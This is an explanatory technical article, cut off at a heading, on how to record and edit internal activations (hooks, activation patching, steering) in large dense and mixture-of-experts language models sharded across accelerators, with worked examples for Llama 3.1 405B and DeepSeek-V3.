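# Capturing and editing internal activations in mixture-of-experts models sharded across many nodes

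## Background on activations, mixture-of-experts models and the ways of splitting them

A large language model processes text as vectors, or lists of numbers. For each token (a word or piece of a word), it computes a long series of intermediate vectors between input and output, called activations. To find out how a model arrives at its answers, interpretability researchers record these activations, or change them by replacing them or adding something to them, and measure how the output changes. This takes a few lines of code if the whole model is on one accelerator (a graphics processor or similar chip). The largest openly downloadable models do not fit on one accelerator, and some do not fit on a machine with eight. Engineers therefore spread such a model over many accelerators, and the activation a researcher wants may be split across several chips, or exist only as partial sums that the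 chips have not yet added together.

Two models illustrate the two main designs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) describes Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model, which uses all of its 405 billion parameters (the learned numbers, or weights) for every token. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (DeepSeek, 2024) describes DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, which uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. Difficulties that appear in both models come from their size, while those that appear only in DeepSeek-V3 come from its selective use of parameters.

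Researchers have mostly worked on much smaller models. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, surveyed 184 interpretability papers. Of those that appeared since February 2023, 60.6% studied models scoring below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, although far stronger open models existed by then. They suggest that engineering and infrastructure explain part of the gap. This is plausible, but one can't tell from a count of papers whether the cause was instead habit or convenience.

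### One token through a layer

A transformer, the design of both models, is a stack of layers. A token enters as a vector of fixed width, and each layer computes two updates and adds them to that vector. In the notation of Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, the vector for one token after layer l is

h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + f(l)

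where a(l) is the output of the layer's attention block and f(l) the output of its feed-forward block. The formula leaves out some rescaling steps. Researchers call the running vector h the residual stream. Each block reads from it and adds to it, so it is the usual place to look for what the model has computed so far.

The attention block moves information between tokens through many heads that work in parallel. Each head multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to obtain a query, a key and a value. It compares the token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, converts the resulting scores into weights that sum to one, and returns the weighted average of the corresponding values. An output matrix combines the results of all heads into one vector as wide as the residual stream. The feed-forward block processes each token separately. It expands the vector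 to a greater width, applies a nonlinear function and projects the result back to the original width. After the last layer, another matrix turns the residual stream into a logit, or score, for every token in the vocabulary, and these logits determine the probabilities of the next token.

An MoE layer keeps the attention block and replaces the single feed-forward block with many smaller ones, the experts. A small network, the router, computes a score for each expert from the token's vector u, keeps the k highest scores and (in DeepSeek-V3) rescales them to sum to one. Only the selected experts run, and the layer adds up their outputs after multiplying each by that expert's rescaled score.

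Suppose four experts have scores of 0.90, 0.58, 0.60 and 0.10 for a token, and k is 2. Only the first and third experts run, with weights 0.90/1.50 = 0.6 and 0.60/1.50 = 0.4, and the layer returns 0.6·E1(u) + 0.4·E3(u). If a researcher edits u slightly and the second score rises from 0.58 to 0.61, the second expert replaces the third. The output then jumps to a different mixture, unlike in a dense layer, which has no such threshold.

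Many MoE models also have a shared expert, which processes every token regardless of which experts the router selects. Each MoE layer in DeepSeek-V3 has one shared expert and 256 routed experts, eight of which process each token. The model's full selection rule also balances the load between experts and limits how many machines each token can be sent to. Qwen3-235B-A22B, an MoE model from Alibaba, has 128 experts per layer, uses eight per token and has no shared expert, according to *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026).

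Nearly all of an MoE model's parameters are in its experts. *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025) counts 11.5 billion parameters in each MoE layer of DeepSeek-V3, with 11.3 billion of them in the layer's 257 experts. Across the model's 58 MoE layers, the experts hold about 656 billion parameters, or 98% of the model. One expert has about 44 million parameters. Each token uses nine experts per layer, which together have 396 million, exactly as many as the ordinary feed-forward block in each of the model's first three layers, which have no experts. Using only nine experts reduces computation, but all of them must stay in memory because the next token may need any of them.

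### Reading and changing activations

The basic tool is the hook, a function that a researcher attaches to one module of the model and that runs whenever the module does. In PyTorch, a widely used software library for neural networks, five lines are enough on one accelerator:

```python
saved = []
def hook(module, inputs, output):
    saved.append(output.clone())     # read the activation
    return output + alpha * v        # replace it
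model.layers[20].mlp.register_forward_hook(hook)
```

Each time the feed-forward block with index 20 finishes, PyTorch passes its output to the function, which stores a copy and returns an altered version for the model to use instead. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues demonstrate this kind of edit on Llama 3.1 8B. Given the prompt "The truth is the", a hook sets three numbers inside one feed-forward block to 10, and the model's continuation changes to the opposite meaning, for instance from "truth" to "lie". The five lines assume that `output` is the complete vector for each token, which is true on one accelerator. On a split model, every process runs its own copy of the hook, and each copy receives only what its own accelerator holds at that moment.

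Activation patching uses hooks to test which part of a model matters for a given behaviour. Rai and colleagues describe it as three runs. In the clean run, the model receives "The capital city of France is" and outputs "Paris", while a hook saves its activations. In the corrupted run, Italy replaces France in the prompt and the model outputs "Rome". The patched run repeats the corrupted prompt, but a hook replaces one activation with the corresponding one saved from the clean run. If the output shifts back towards "Paris", that activation carried relevant information.

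A common measure is the logit difference, here the score of "Paris" minus the score of "Rome". With invented numbers, let it be 4.0 in the clean run, −2.0 in the corrupted run and 2.5 in the patched run. The restored fraction is

(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (2.5 + 2.0) / (4.0 + 2.0) = 0.75

so this single activation brings back three quarters of the difference. Researchers also patch in the other direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one, to see whether the behaviour breaks. The first direction tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour to some degree, the second whether it is necessary. Replacing an activation with zeros is a cruder version of the second test. As Rai and colleagues warn, zeros may be unlike anything the model met in training, and the damage may then come from the strangeness of the input and not from the loss of the component.

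Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers of 128 attention heads, so patching each head separately takes 16,128 patched runs for one pair of prompts. Attribution patching uses gradients to approximate the effect of patching each component. It covers all components with two forward passes and one backward pass, but is less accurate.

Steering changes behaviour on purpose. The researcher adds a chosen vector v, multiplied by a strength α, to an activation h:

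h′ = h + αv

A common choice for v is the difference between the average activations on two sets of prompts, such as polite and rude ones. The fourth line of the hook above does this. In an MoE model, researchers can also steer by changing the router's scores so that certain experts run more or less often.

Two other tools need large stores of recorded activations for training. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts from an activation whether some property is present, such as whether the text is French. An accurate probe shows that the activation correlates with the property, but not whether the model uses it. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that converts an activation into a longer vector with few nonzero entries, from which it can approximately rebuild the original. Researchers hope that each entry corresponds to one recognisable feature.

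### Why the weights do not fit

The published dimensions of the two models are as follows.

| | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 126 | 61, of which 58 have experts |
| Residual width | 16,384 | 7,168 |
| Attention heads per layer | 128 | 128 |
| Experts per MoE layer | none | 256 routed, 1 shared |
| Experts used per token | none | 8 routed, 1 shared |
| Parameters in total | 405 billion | 671 billion |
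| Parameters used per token | 405 billion | 37 billion |

At 2 bytes per parameter, the usual 16-bit format, the weights of Llama 3.1 405B take 810 GB. Meta trained it on NVIDIA's H100 accelerator, which has 80 GB of memory, so a node (one machine, normally with eight accelerators) has 640 GB. Meta therefore runs the 16-bit model on 16 accelerators in two nodes. DeepSeek-V3 does most of its matrix multiplications in an 8-bit format, and at 1 byte per parameter its weights take 671 GB, just more than one H100 node holds. The later H200 has 141 GB, or 1,128 GB per node, and the experiments in *Faster MoE LLM Inference for Extremely Large Models* (2025) ran DeepSeek-V3 on one such node. At 2 bytes per parameter, the model would take 1,342 GB, more than that node holds.

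A researcher can avoid the second machine by storing the weights in fewer bits, but would then be studying an altered model. Meta's 8-bit version of Llama converts most of the feed-forward weights but none of the attention weights. By rough arithmetic, this brings the total to about 480 GB. Meta found that without an upper limit on the scaling factors, the model occasionally produced corrupted responses even though its benchmark scores stayed strong. With the limit, the conversion had very little effect on responses. Still, good scores alone do not show that a model behaves the same way in two numerical formats, let alone that its internal activations match.

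Open models have since grown. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) presents two successors from DeepSeek. The larger, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion per token. It keeps the 61 layers and the residual width of 7,168 but has 384 routed experts per layer, of which six run. Even at half a byte per parameter, its weights would take 800 GB. The smaller, V4-Flash, has 284 billion parameters and uses 13 billion per token. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026), citing the official model card, reports that its experts are in a 4-bit format and the rest in 8 bits. It therefore needs less than 284 GB and fits easily on one node. In the first three layers of both models, a fixed hash function replaces the learned choice of experts. Other large open MoE models of this generation are Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 and Z.ai's GLM-5, and *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Mixture-of-Experts* (2026)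 already cites a technical report on Kimi K3.

A model needs memory for its key-value cache as well as its weights. It answers a prompt in two phases. In prefill it processes all tokens of the prompt in parallel, and in decode it generates new tokens one at a time, with a full pass through the layers for each. The cache stores the keys and values of earlier tokens so that the model doesn't have to recompute them at every step. Llama 3.1 405B shares 8 sets of keys and values among its 128 heads, and each key or value has 128 numbers, a head size that *Parallelization Strategies for Dense LLM Deployment* (2026) also lists. The cache therefore holds 2 × 8 × 128 = 2,048 numbers per token and layer. At 2 bytes per number, a text of 131,072 tokens takes about 68 GB across all layers. DeepSeek-V3 caches a compressed version with 576 numbers per token and layer, so the same text takes about 9 GB.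 An edit to the residual stream during prefill changes the keys and values that later layers store, so it continues to affect every token the model generates afterwards.

### Four ways of dividing the work

A distributed run consists of several processes, called ranks, and each rank normally drives one accelerator. Engineers can split the model across ranks in four ways, which they often combine.

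Tensor parallelism (TP) cuts each large weight matrix into pieces and gives every rank one piece. All ranks work on the same layer at the same time, and each computes only part of the result. An all-reduce then adds up the partial results and gives every rank the total. If one rank holds (1, 2) and another holds (3, 4), both hold (4, 6) afterwards.

Pipeline parallelism (PP) divides the stack of layers and leaves the matrices whole. The first rank or group of ranks computes the first layers and sends the residual stream to the next group, which continues from there. PP requires communication only at the boundaries between groups, so it tolerates slow connections better.

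Expert parallelism (EP) distributes the experts of an MoE layer across ranks. After the router selects the experts for each token, the ranks send the token's vector to the ranks that hold those experts through an all-to-all, an exchange in which every rank sends different data to every other rank. A second all-to-all returns the experts' outputs to the token's original rank.

In data parallelism (DP), several ranks or groups of ranks hold copies of the same weights and process different requests. During inference (running a trained model), copies of the whole model do not need to exchange activations. The copies may also cover only part of a model, such as its attention blocks.

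The combination of splitting methods depends largely on the speed of the connections. On DeepSeek's machines, the link between accelerators within a node carries 160 GB per second, and the network between nodes carries 50 GB per second. Within each of its two machines, Meta uses tensor parallelism, which requires the ranks to communicate in every layer, and it uses pipeline parallelism between the machines. DeepSeek's own service uses far more accelerators than memory requires so that it can answer many users at once. The smallest unit for prefill has 32 accelerators on 4 nodes, with 4-way tensor and 8-way data parallelism for attention and 32-way expert parallelism for the MoE layers. The smallest unit for decode has 320 accelerators on 40 nodes, and each accelerator hosts a single expert. A researcher following one prompt from its first token to the end of the answer would have to collect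 activations from both arrangements.

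## A derivation of where activations sit under tensor and pipeline parallelism

Meta's two-machine setup for Llama 3.1 405B uses eight-way tensor parallelism within each machine and a two-stage pipeline across the machines (TP 8, PP 2). Let ranks 0 to 7 be the accelerators of the first machine and ranks 8 to 15 those of the second. If the pipeline divides the 126 layers evenly, the first machine runs layers 0 to 62 and the second runs layers 63 to 125. The values a hook receives on each rank depend on how the software splits the layer's matrices.

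### The column split and the row split

Shoeybi, Patwary and colleagues (2019), in *Megatron-LM*, described the cut that later software adopted. They start with a feed-forward block of two matrices. Let u be the vector that enters the block, A the matrix that expands it, φ the nonlinear function and B the matrix that projects back to the original width:

n = φ(uA)

f = nB

The entries of n are the block's neurons. With eight ranks, the software cuts A by columns into A0 to A7, and B by rows into B0 to B7. Rank r receives all of u and computes

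n_r = φ(u·A_r)

p_r = n_r·B_r

Each column of A produces one neuron, so n_r contains finished values for one eighth of the neurons. Each neuron then contributes its value times its own row of B to the output, and rank r adds up the contributions of its own neurons only. The output of the block is therefore

f = p_0 + p_1 + … + p_7

Every p_r is as wide as f, but it is only a partial sum. The ranks obtain f from the all-reduce that follows.

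Suppose two ranks each hold one neuron. Let u be (1, 2) and let φ replace negative numbers with zero. The columns of A are (3, −1) and (1, 1), and the rows of B are (2, 0) and (1, −1). The first rank computes its neuron as 3 − 2 = 1 and its partial sum as (2, 0). The second rank computes its neuron as 1 + 2 = 3 and its partial sum as (3, −3). After the all-reduce, both ranks hold the total, (5, −3).

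If the software cut A by rows, each rank would hold only part of the sum that φ takes as input. For the first neuron, those parts are 3 and −2. Applying φ to each part and adding the results gives 3, but the correct value is φ(3 − 2) = 1. The ranks would therefore have to communicate before φ as well as after B. Cutting A by columns first avoids the communication before φ and leaves one all-reduce per block in the forward pass.

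Llama's feed-forward block has two expanding matrices, gate and up. It applies φ to the gate values and multiplies the result, entry by entry, by the up values. If the software cuts both matrices at the same columns, this product needs no communication either. Red Hat's *distributed inference with vllm* (2025) describes this arrangement for Llama models. vLLM, an open-source inference engine, can pack several such matrices into one and cut each separately. On Llama 3.1 405B, each rank's output from a packed gate-and-up matrix would be 6,656 gate values followed by 6,656 up values. Joining the eight outputs end to end would produce alternating blocks of gate and up values, so a researcher would have to split each output into its gate and up halves first.

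Attention follows the same pattern. The software splits the query, key and value matrices by columns, along the boundaries between heads, and each rank computes its own heads in full. It splits the output matrix by rows, so each rank produces a full-width partial sum, and an all-reduce adds the eight partial sums. A forward pass through Llama 3.1 405B has two all-reduces per layer, or 252 in total, not counting the embedding.

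*TPHC* (2026) describes tensor parallelism the same way but also cites newer designs that differ. One drops the all-reduce after selected attention blocks, and *TPHC* itself removes the summation of the ranks' outputs. In such models, ranks may hold different vectors where Llama's ranks hold identical copies, so the table below applies only to the standard arrangement.

### What each rank holds

For Llama 3.1 405B at TP 8, the split gives the following values for each token.

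| Hook point | Whole value | On one rank | How to obtain the whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 16,384 numbers | full copy | read one rank |
| Normalised input of a block | 16,384 numbers | full copy | read one rank |
| Queries | 128 heads of 128 numbers | 16 heads | gather |
| Keys (and likewise values) | 8 heads of 128 numbers | 1 head | gather |
| Head outputs, before the output matrix | 128 heads of 128 numbers | 16 heads | gather |
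| Attention output before the all-reduce | 16,384 numbers | partial sum, full width | sum |
| Feed-forward neurons | 53,248 numbers | 6,656 neurons | gather |
| Feed-forward output before the all-reduce | 16,384 numbers | partial sum, full width | sum |
| Either block's output after the all-reduce | 16,384 numbers | full copy | read one rank |
| Logits | 128,000 numbers | 16,000 numbers | gather |

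Gathering means concatenating the slices in rank order, and summing means adding the vectors entry by entry, as the model's own all-reduce does.

The residual stream is complete on every rank because Shoeybi and colleagues chose to duplicate work. Every rank performs the same addition and normalisation on its own copy, rather than one rank adding each block's output to the stream and sending the result to the others. All ranks start with the same vector and receive the same totals, so their copies stay equal. If a hook saves the residual stream on every rank, seven of the eight files are redundant.

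A slice is easy to recognise, since a tensor with 6,656 entries can't be all 53,248 neurons, but a partial sum has the expected width and looks like an ordinary activation. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues, 2026) trains small decoders that translate activations into predicted words, and attaches them to six types of hook point per layer. All six are as wide as the residual stream, so checking the tensor's shape would not reveal whether the all-reduce had already run. The interpretability company Goodfire avoided this problem in *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, where it recorded activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter MoE model, on eight accelerators. It captured the residual stream after the model had added the feed-forward output, when every rank already had the whole vector.

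Work on single heads often needs no gathering. To find what one head adds to the residual stream, the rank that holds the head multiplies its 128 numbers by the matching 128 rows of the output matrix, which gives a complete vector of 16,384 numbers. Each of the 8 key-value heads is also on the same rank as the 16 query heads it serves. When there are more ranks than key-value heads, vLLM stores copies of the key-value heads. At TP 16, each would be on two ranks, so a plain gather would return 16 heads, with every head appearing twice.

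The software splits the logits by vocabulary across the ranks on the second machine. To compute the logit difference between tokens 20,000 and 70,000, a researcher needs entry 4,000 on rank 9 and entry 6,000 on rank 12. Moving these two numbers transfers far less data than gathering all the logits, which take up about 1 GB for a prompt of 4,096 tokens at 2 bytes per logit. To compute probabilities, every rank also needs the sum of exponentials over the entire vocabulary. The input embedding is also split by vocabulary. Each token's vector is stored on one rank, the other seven contribute zeros, and an all-reduce gives all eight the vector. For each token, a hook placed before that all-reduce would receive zeros on seven ranks.

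Attribution patching needs gradients, whose layout is the reverse of the activations'. Before the all-reduce at the end of a block, each rank holds a partial sum of the activation. A small change to any of the eight partial sums has the same effect on the total, so the gradient there is the same full vector g on every rank. At the start of the block, all ranks hold the same input, but each computes only the gradient that flows back through its own matrices, so Shoeybi and colleagues sum these gradients with an all-reduce at that point in the backward pass.

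This makes it cheap to estimate the effect of patching a whole block. The estimate is the difference between the clean and corrupted outputs, multiplied entry by entry by the gradient and added up. Each rank can do this with its own partial sums:

(f_clean − f_corrupted)·g = Σ_r (p_r,clean − p_r,corrupted)·g

The ranks then add eight single numbers and never have to assemble the vectors.

### Sequence parallelism

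Keeping a full copy of the residual stream on each of eight ranks takes up memory, which is a problem in training because the software must store many activations for the backward pass. In *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models*, Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues (2022) noticed that normalisation and residual addition treat each token separately, so the ranks can divide these steps by token. They call this sequence parallelism and combine it with tensor parallelism.

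The change replaces the all-reduce after each block with a reduce-scatter, which adds the partial sums but gives each rank the totals for only its own share of the tokens. Each rank adds these totals to its part of the residual stream and normalises the result. An all-gather then collects the normalised vectors of all tokens on every rank, because the next column-split matrix needs them. A common form of all-reduce consists of a reduce-scatter followed by an all-gather, so the amount of data communicated stays the same.

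With eight ranks and a prompt of 4,096 tokens, each rank holds the residual stream of 512 tokens at its full width of 16,384. Token 1,300, counting from zero, is at index 276 on rank 2. Reading only one rank would now silently drop seven eighths of the prompt, so the researcher has to gather along the token dimension. Steering every token means adding v on each rank to the tokens it holds, while steering only the last token of the prompt requires an edit on rank 7 alone. Heads and neurons keep the layout in the table because the all-gather restores all tokens before those computations begin.

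Korthikanti and colleagues estimate the saving for a standard transformer. One layer needs 34 units of activation memory in training, excluding a term for the attention weights that depends on the length of the text. Eight-way tensor parallelism lowers this to 13 units per rank, because 10 of the 34 stay duplicated on every rank. Sequence parallelism divides those 10 as well, for a total of 4.25. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) considers the method useful mainly in training. But the layout also occurs at inference, as in NVIDIA's *core.tensor_parallel.inference_layers*, where the row-split layer ends in a reduce-scatter. Researchers should therefore check which layout their software uses even if they never train the model.

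Papers use the term "sequence parallelism" for different layouts. *Folding Tensor and Sequence Parallelism for Memory-Efficient Transformer Training & Inference* (2026) uses it for a layout in which every rank stores all the weights and processes its own part of the text, exchanging keys and values with the others. *Sequence Parallelism* (2021) also has all devices share the same parameters. A hook on the feed-forward neurons would receive all neurons for some of the tokens under that layout, but only some of the neurons for all tokens under Korthikanti and colleagues' layout.

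### Three ways an edit goes wrong

The background section's steering hook returns the module's output plus αv. Suppose a researcher attaches it to all eight ranks at a point before the all-reduce. Each rank adds αv to its own partial sum, and the all-reduce adds up everything:

Σ_r (p_r + αv) = f + 8αv

Suppose the partial sums for one entry of the vector are 0.3, −0.1, 0.2, 0.0, 0.4, −0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, which total 0.8. If αv is 0.5 in this entry, the result should be 1.3, but the model continues with 4.8 because each of the eight ranks adds 0.5 before the all-reduce. The run doesn't crash, and the error can easily go unnoticed because researchers usually try several values of α and keep the one that works. An α of 1 found this way would correspond to an α of 8 on a single accelerator. To correct the error, the researcher can add αv on one rank only, add αv/8 on each rank, or move the hook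 after the all-reduce and add αv on all eight.

Some edits are safe on partial sums. Doubling every partial sum doubles the total, and setting all eight to zero sets the total to zero. An edit e works before the all-reduce if e(p_0) + … + e(p_7) equals e(p_0 + … + p_7). Adding a fixed vector and capping each entry at a maximum both fail this test. Activation patching gives the correct total if every rank saves its own partial sum in the clean run and restores it in the patched run. If every rank inserts the complete clean vector instead, the model receives eight times that vector.

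The second mistake is to edit after the all-reduce, but on only one rank. For example, suppose two ranks each hold a copy of a residual stream with a single entry of 2, and the researcher wants to add 1. For simplicity, there is no normalisation and the next block is linear, with the first rank contributing 0.5 times its input and the second 1.5 times. If both ranks make the edit, both hold 3, the block adds 1.5 + 4.5 = 6, and both end up with 9. If only the first rank makes the edit, the block adds 1.5 + 3 = 4.5, so the first rank ends up with 7.5 and the second with 6.5.

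Both values are wrong, and they stay 1 apart because every later all-reduce adds the same amount to both. On Llama, one rank's 16 heads and 6,656 neurons would respond directly to the edit, while those on the other seven would not. If the edit is on the second machine, the logits for one eighth of the vocabulary also come from a different residual stream than the rest. Comparing the copies across ranks after an edit reveals the error. The same check is useful when a hook adds random noise, since each rank must draw the same random numbers.

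The third mistake concerns indices. Llama 3.1 405B numbers its heads from 0 to 127, but each rank numbers its own from 0 to 15. Suppose a researcher wants to set the output of head 5 to zero and runs the same code on all eight ranks. Every rank has a head with local index 5, so the code removes heads 5, 21, 37, 53, 69, 85, 101 and 117. With head 37, the opposite happens. Its numbers would begin at position 37 × 128 = 4,736, but each rank's tensor has only 2,048 entries. PyTorch treats this range as empty and does nothing, without raising an error. The researcher might conclude that head 37 has no effect on the model. A correct hook first works out which rank has the head:

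```python
owner, local = divmod(37, 16)        # rank 2, local head 5
def hook(module, inputs, output):
    if tp_rank == owner:
        output = output.clone()
        output[..., local*128:(local+1)*128] = 0
    return output
```

`tp_rank` is the rank's position within its machine, from 0 to 7. The same conversion works for neurons with 6,656 in place of 16, so neuron 20,000 is local neuron 32 on the rank with `tp_rank` 3.

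### When the software merges steps

In a fast engine, the residual stream may not exist as a separate tensor where the researcher expects it, although the table treats it as a tensor that a hook can reach. Before each block, Llama normalises the residual stream by dividing the vector by the root mean square of its entries and multiplying each entry by a learned weight. The block receives the normalised vector, while the residual stream continues unscaled. vLLM fuses this step with the preceding residual addition in one function, which takes the latest block output and the old residual stream, adds them, and returns both the normalised sum and the new residual stream. Until that function runs, the block output and the old residual stream are separate tensors.

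Let the old residual stream be (1, 1) and the block output (2, 3), with all learned weights equal to 1. The new residual stream is (3, 4). Its root mean square is about 3.54, so the normalised vector is about (0.85, 1.13). A hook on the block output records (2, 3), and a hook on the first result of the normalisation function records (0.85, 1.13). Neither hook records the residual stream, although both recorded vectors have the same width as it.

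The difference matters even more for edits, because if a researcher adds v to the normalised vector, only the next block receives it, and the residual stream that later layers read does not contain v. To steer the residual stream, the researcher can add v to either the block output or the old residual stream before the function combines them. Adding it to both gives 2v. If the block output is still a partial sum, the researcher must again add v on only one rank.

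vLLM can merge the all-reduce into the same operation. The input to its function fused_allreduce_rms_norm in vLLM is each rank's partial sum, and the outputs are the normalised vector and the new residual stream. With this path, the complete output of the attention block never exists on its own. A researcher who wants it must save the residual stream before and after and subtract, which introduces some rounding error. The fast version also writes the new residual stream into the memory that previously held the partial sum. A hook that stores a reference to that tensor without copying it will later find the residual stream there instead. This is why the hook in the background section calls `clone()`.

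vLLM's *fused_allreduce_gemma_rms_norm*, a version for Google's Gemma models, uses separate steps instead of the merged path when it runs on a single rank, when the batch exceeds a size limit, or when the fast code does not support the number format. The model computes the same function either way, but the intermediate tensors differ. A hook can therefore receive a different tensor when the model moves from one accelerator to eight, and a hook that works for a long prompt can fail for a short one.

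### Hooks across pipeline stages

Each group of ranks in a pipeline forms a stage. In the Llama example, layer 100 exists only on the second stage, ranks 8 to 15, so a hook on it must be registered there. Code that looks for the layer on ranks 0 to 7 will find nothing or an empty placeholder. The logits are available only on the last stage, so a script on rank 0 that measures the effect of a patch must wait for another rank to send the result.

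Ordinary activation patching stays within one layer, so each rank can save and restore its own share without communication between stages. But a researcher may also want to insert the residual stream from layer 20 at layer 100, for example to test whether later layers can use an early representation. The ranks of the first machine hold the layer-20 vectors, and all eight ranks of the second machine need a copy. For a prompt of 4,096 tokens, the vectors take 134 MB at 2 bytes per number. The first machine can send them over the network once, and the second can then distribute them over its faster internal links.

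An activation can be transferred from layer 20 to layer 100 within a single run, because the model reaches layer 20 first. A transfer from layer 100 to layer 20 needs a second run, as it would on one accelerator. *FlexModel* (Choi, Asif and colleagues, 2023) describes software that gathers activations for editing. The software does not gather across pipeline stages, because stages never hold parts of the same activation. However, if an engine delays the residual addition, as vLLM does, the vector at a stage boundary may still be two tensors that the next stage has to add.

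Pipeline stages also work on different prompts at the same time. If a batch passed through two machines undivided, each machine would be idle while the other worked. Engineers therefore divide the batch into micro-batches that follow each other through the stages. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports tests with two micro-batches.

| Step | Ranks 0–7, layers 0–62 | Ranks 8–15, layers 63–125 |
|---|---|---|
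| 1 | prompts 0–3 | idle |
| 2 | prompts 4–7 | prompts 0–3 |
| 3 | idle | prompts 4–7 |

A hook on layer 20 runs in steps 1 and 2, and a hook on layer 100 runs in steps 2 and 3. If the hook on layer 100 uses the latest activation from layer 20, it may insert the vectors of prompts 4 to 7 into prompts 0 to 3. When the prompts have equal lengths, the tensors have the same shape, so no error appears. The researcher should label every saved activation with its prompt, token position and layer, and look it up by that label. A hook that adds the same v everywhere doesn't need labels.

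Generating text multiplies the number of hook calls. Meta's tests used 4,096 input tokens and 256 output tokens per prompt. Prefill produces the first output token, and each of the other 255 takes a decode pass, so with two micro-batches a hook runs 2 × 256 = 512 times. For each micro-batch, it receives 4,096 tokens per prompt during prefill and one per prompt in each decode pass. Code that saves activations has to handle both shapes and keep each prompt's tokens in order.

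### Comparing with an unsplit model

Most of these mistakes produce plausible numbers and no error message, so a researcher needs a reference to compare against. Llama 3.1 8B, which fits on one accelerator, has the same design as the 405B model. It has 32 layers, 32 attention heads, 8 key-value heads and 14,336 neurons per layer. At TP 8 and PP 2, each rank has 4 heads, 1 key-value head and 1,792 neurons in each of 16 layers. The researcher runs the model once on a single accelerator and once split in this way, reassembles each activation according to the table, and computes

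error = ‖a_split − a_whole‖ / ‖a_whole‖

where ‖a‖ is the length of vector a. The result should be within rounding error at every hook point. It will rarely be exactly zero, because the ranks add numbers in a different order and computer arithmetic rounds after each addition. To distinguish rounding from a mistake, the researcher can repeat the comparison in 32-bit arithmetic. Rounding errors then shrink by several orders of magnitude, while a missing partial sum or an added 8v leaves an error of about the same size.

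The comparison should include the activations and the logits after each type of edit the study uses. The final logits of an unedited run would match even if every saved activation were wrong, because a hook that reads the wrong tensor doesn't change the model's output. For head edits, the comparison should include one head with an index below 4 and one above, since the small model has four heads per rank and the two cases fail differently. The split run should also use the engine settings and batch sizes planned for the large model. Otherwise, vLLM may take the merged path in one run and separate steps in the other.

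## A derivation of where routing and expert outputs sit under expert parallelism

In Meta's setup for Llama 3.1 405B, the eight ranks of a machine always work on the same tokens. In an MoE layer of DeepSeek-V3, ranks hold different tokens as well as different experts. The location of a token's expert outputs therefore depends on which experts the router selects, and a hook that captures them for one prompt may miss them for the next.

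### The routing rule

Let u be the vector that enters the MoE layer for one token. Each routed expert i has a learned vector e_i of the same width and a bias b_i. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives this rule:

s_i = sigmoid(u·e_i)

S = the 8 experts with the highest s_i + b_i, on at most 4 nodes

g_i = s_i / Σ_{j in S} s_j, for each expert i in S

f = E_shared(u) + Σ_{i in S} g_i·E_i(u)

The sigmoid function turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. The biases balance the load across experts. They affect which experts run but do not enter the gate weights g_i. After each training step, DeepSeek lowered the bias of every overloaded expert by 0.001 and raised that of every underloaded one by the same amount, then froze the biases for the last 500 billion tokens.

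In the background section's example, with scores of 0.90, 0.58, 0.60 and 0.10, the first and third experts run. If the second expert has a bias of 0.05, its selection value is 0.63 and it replaces the third. The weights still come from the plain scores, so they are 0.90/1.48 = 0.61 and 0.58/1.48 = 0.39.

The node limit can exclude even the highest-scoring expert. In training, DeepSeek placed 32 experts of each layer on each of eight nodes. For every token, the router adds up the two highest scores on each node and keeps the four nodes with the highest totals. Suppose the first and fourth experts in the example share one node, the second and third share another, and the token may reach only one node. The totals are 1.00 and 1.18, so the token goes to the second node and the expert with a score of 0.90 does not run. In the report, these totals are sums of the plain scores, but an inference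 engine may add the biases first, so a researcher who recomputes the selection should follow the engine's code.

The model was trained with this limit, so software that reproduces its routing must apply the limit to the same groups of 32 experts, even if each group no longer has its own machine. *DeepSeek-V4* drops the node limit and replaces the sigmoid with the square root of ln(1 + e^x), which has no upper bound. Code that recomputes routing for V3 therefore gives wrong results for V4.

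### One token's route during prefill

In DeepSeek's 32-accelerator prefill unit, the ranks form eight attention groups of four, and each group processes its own prompts. With sequence parallelism, each rank holds the residual stream for a quarter of its group's tokens. Each rank also holds eight routed experts per MoE layer. The first three layers use dense feed-forward blocks, and every rank runs a full copy of these on its own tokens.

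Suppose each attention group receives one prompt of 4,096 tokens and experts are assigned to ranks in numerical order. Counting from zero, token 1,500 of prompt 3 is at local index 476 on rank 13. This rank holds the token's complete vector and a copy of the router, so it computes all 256 scores without communication. Suppose the router selects experts 5, 40, 47, 60, 130, 131, 135 and 200.

| Node | Selected experts | Ranks that hold them |
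|---|---|---|
| 0 (ranks 0–7) | 5, 40, 47, 60 | 0, 5, 5, 7 |
| 1 (ranks 8–15) | none | none |
| 2 (ranks 16–23) | 130, 131, 135 | 16, 16, 16 |
| 3 (ranks 24–31) | 200 | 25 |

The dispatch step sends one copy of the vector over the network to each of the three other nodes. Rank 13 is at position 5 in its node, so the copies go to the accelerators at position 5 in the other nodes, which are ranks 5, 21 and 29. Those ranks forward the vector over the faster links within each node to the ranks that hold the experts. Five ranks process the token.

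The combine step takes the opposite path. On each node, the forwarding accelerator adds up the outputs of that node's experts and sends only the sum across the network. Rank 13 receives three vectors and adds them. Since the addition starts before the outputs reach rank 13, the software must first multiply each output by its gate weight. Even a hook on the incoming data at rank 13 would capture three sums, of four, three and one expert outputs, instead of eight separate vectors.

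DeepSeek's training software also rounds the vector to an 8-bit format before dispatch, with one scaling factor for every 128 numbers, and returns the experts' outputs in 16 bits. If an inference engine does the same, a hook at an expert's input reads slightly different numbers from a hook at the router's input, although both nominally record the MoE layer's input.

### The layout changes for decode

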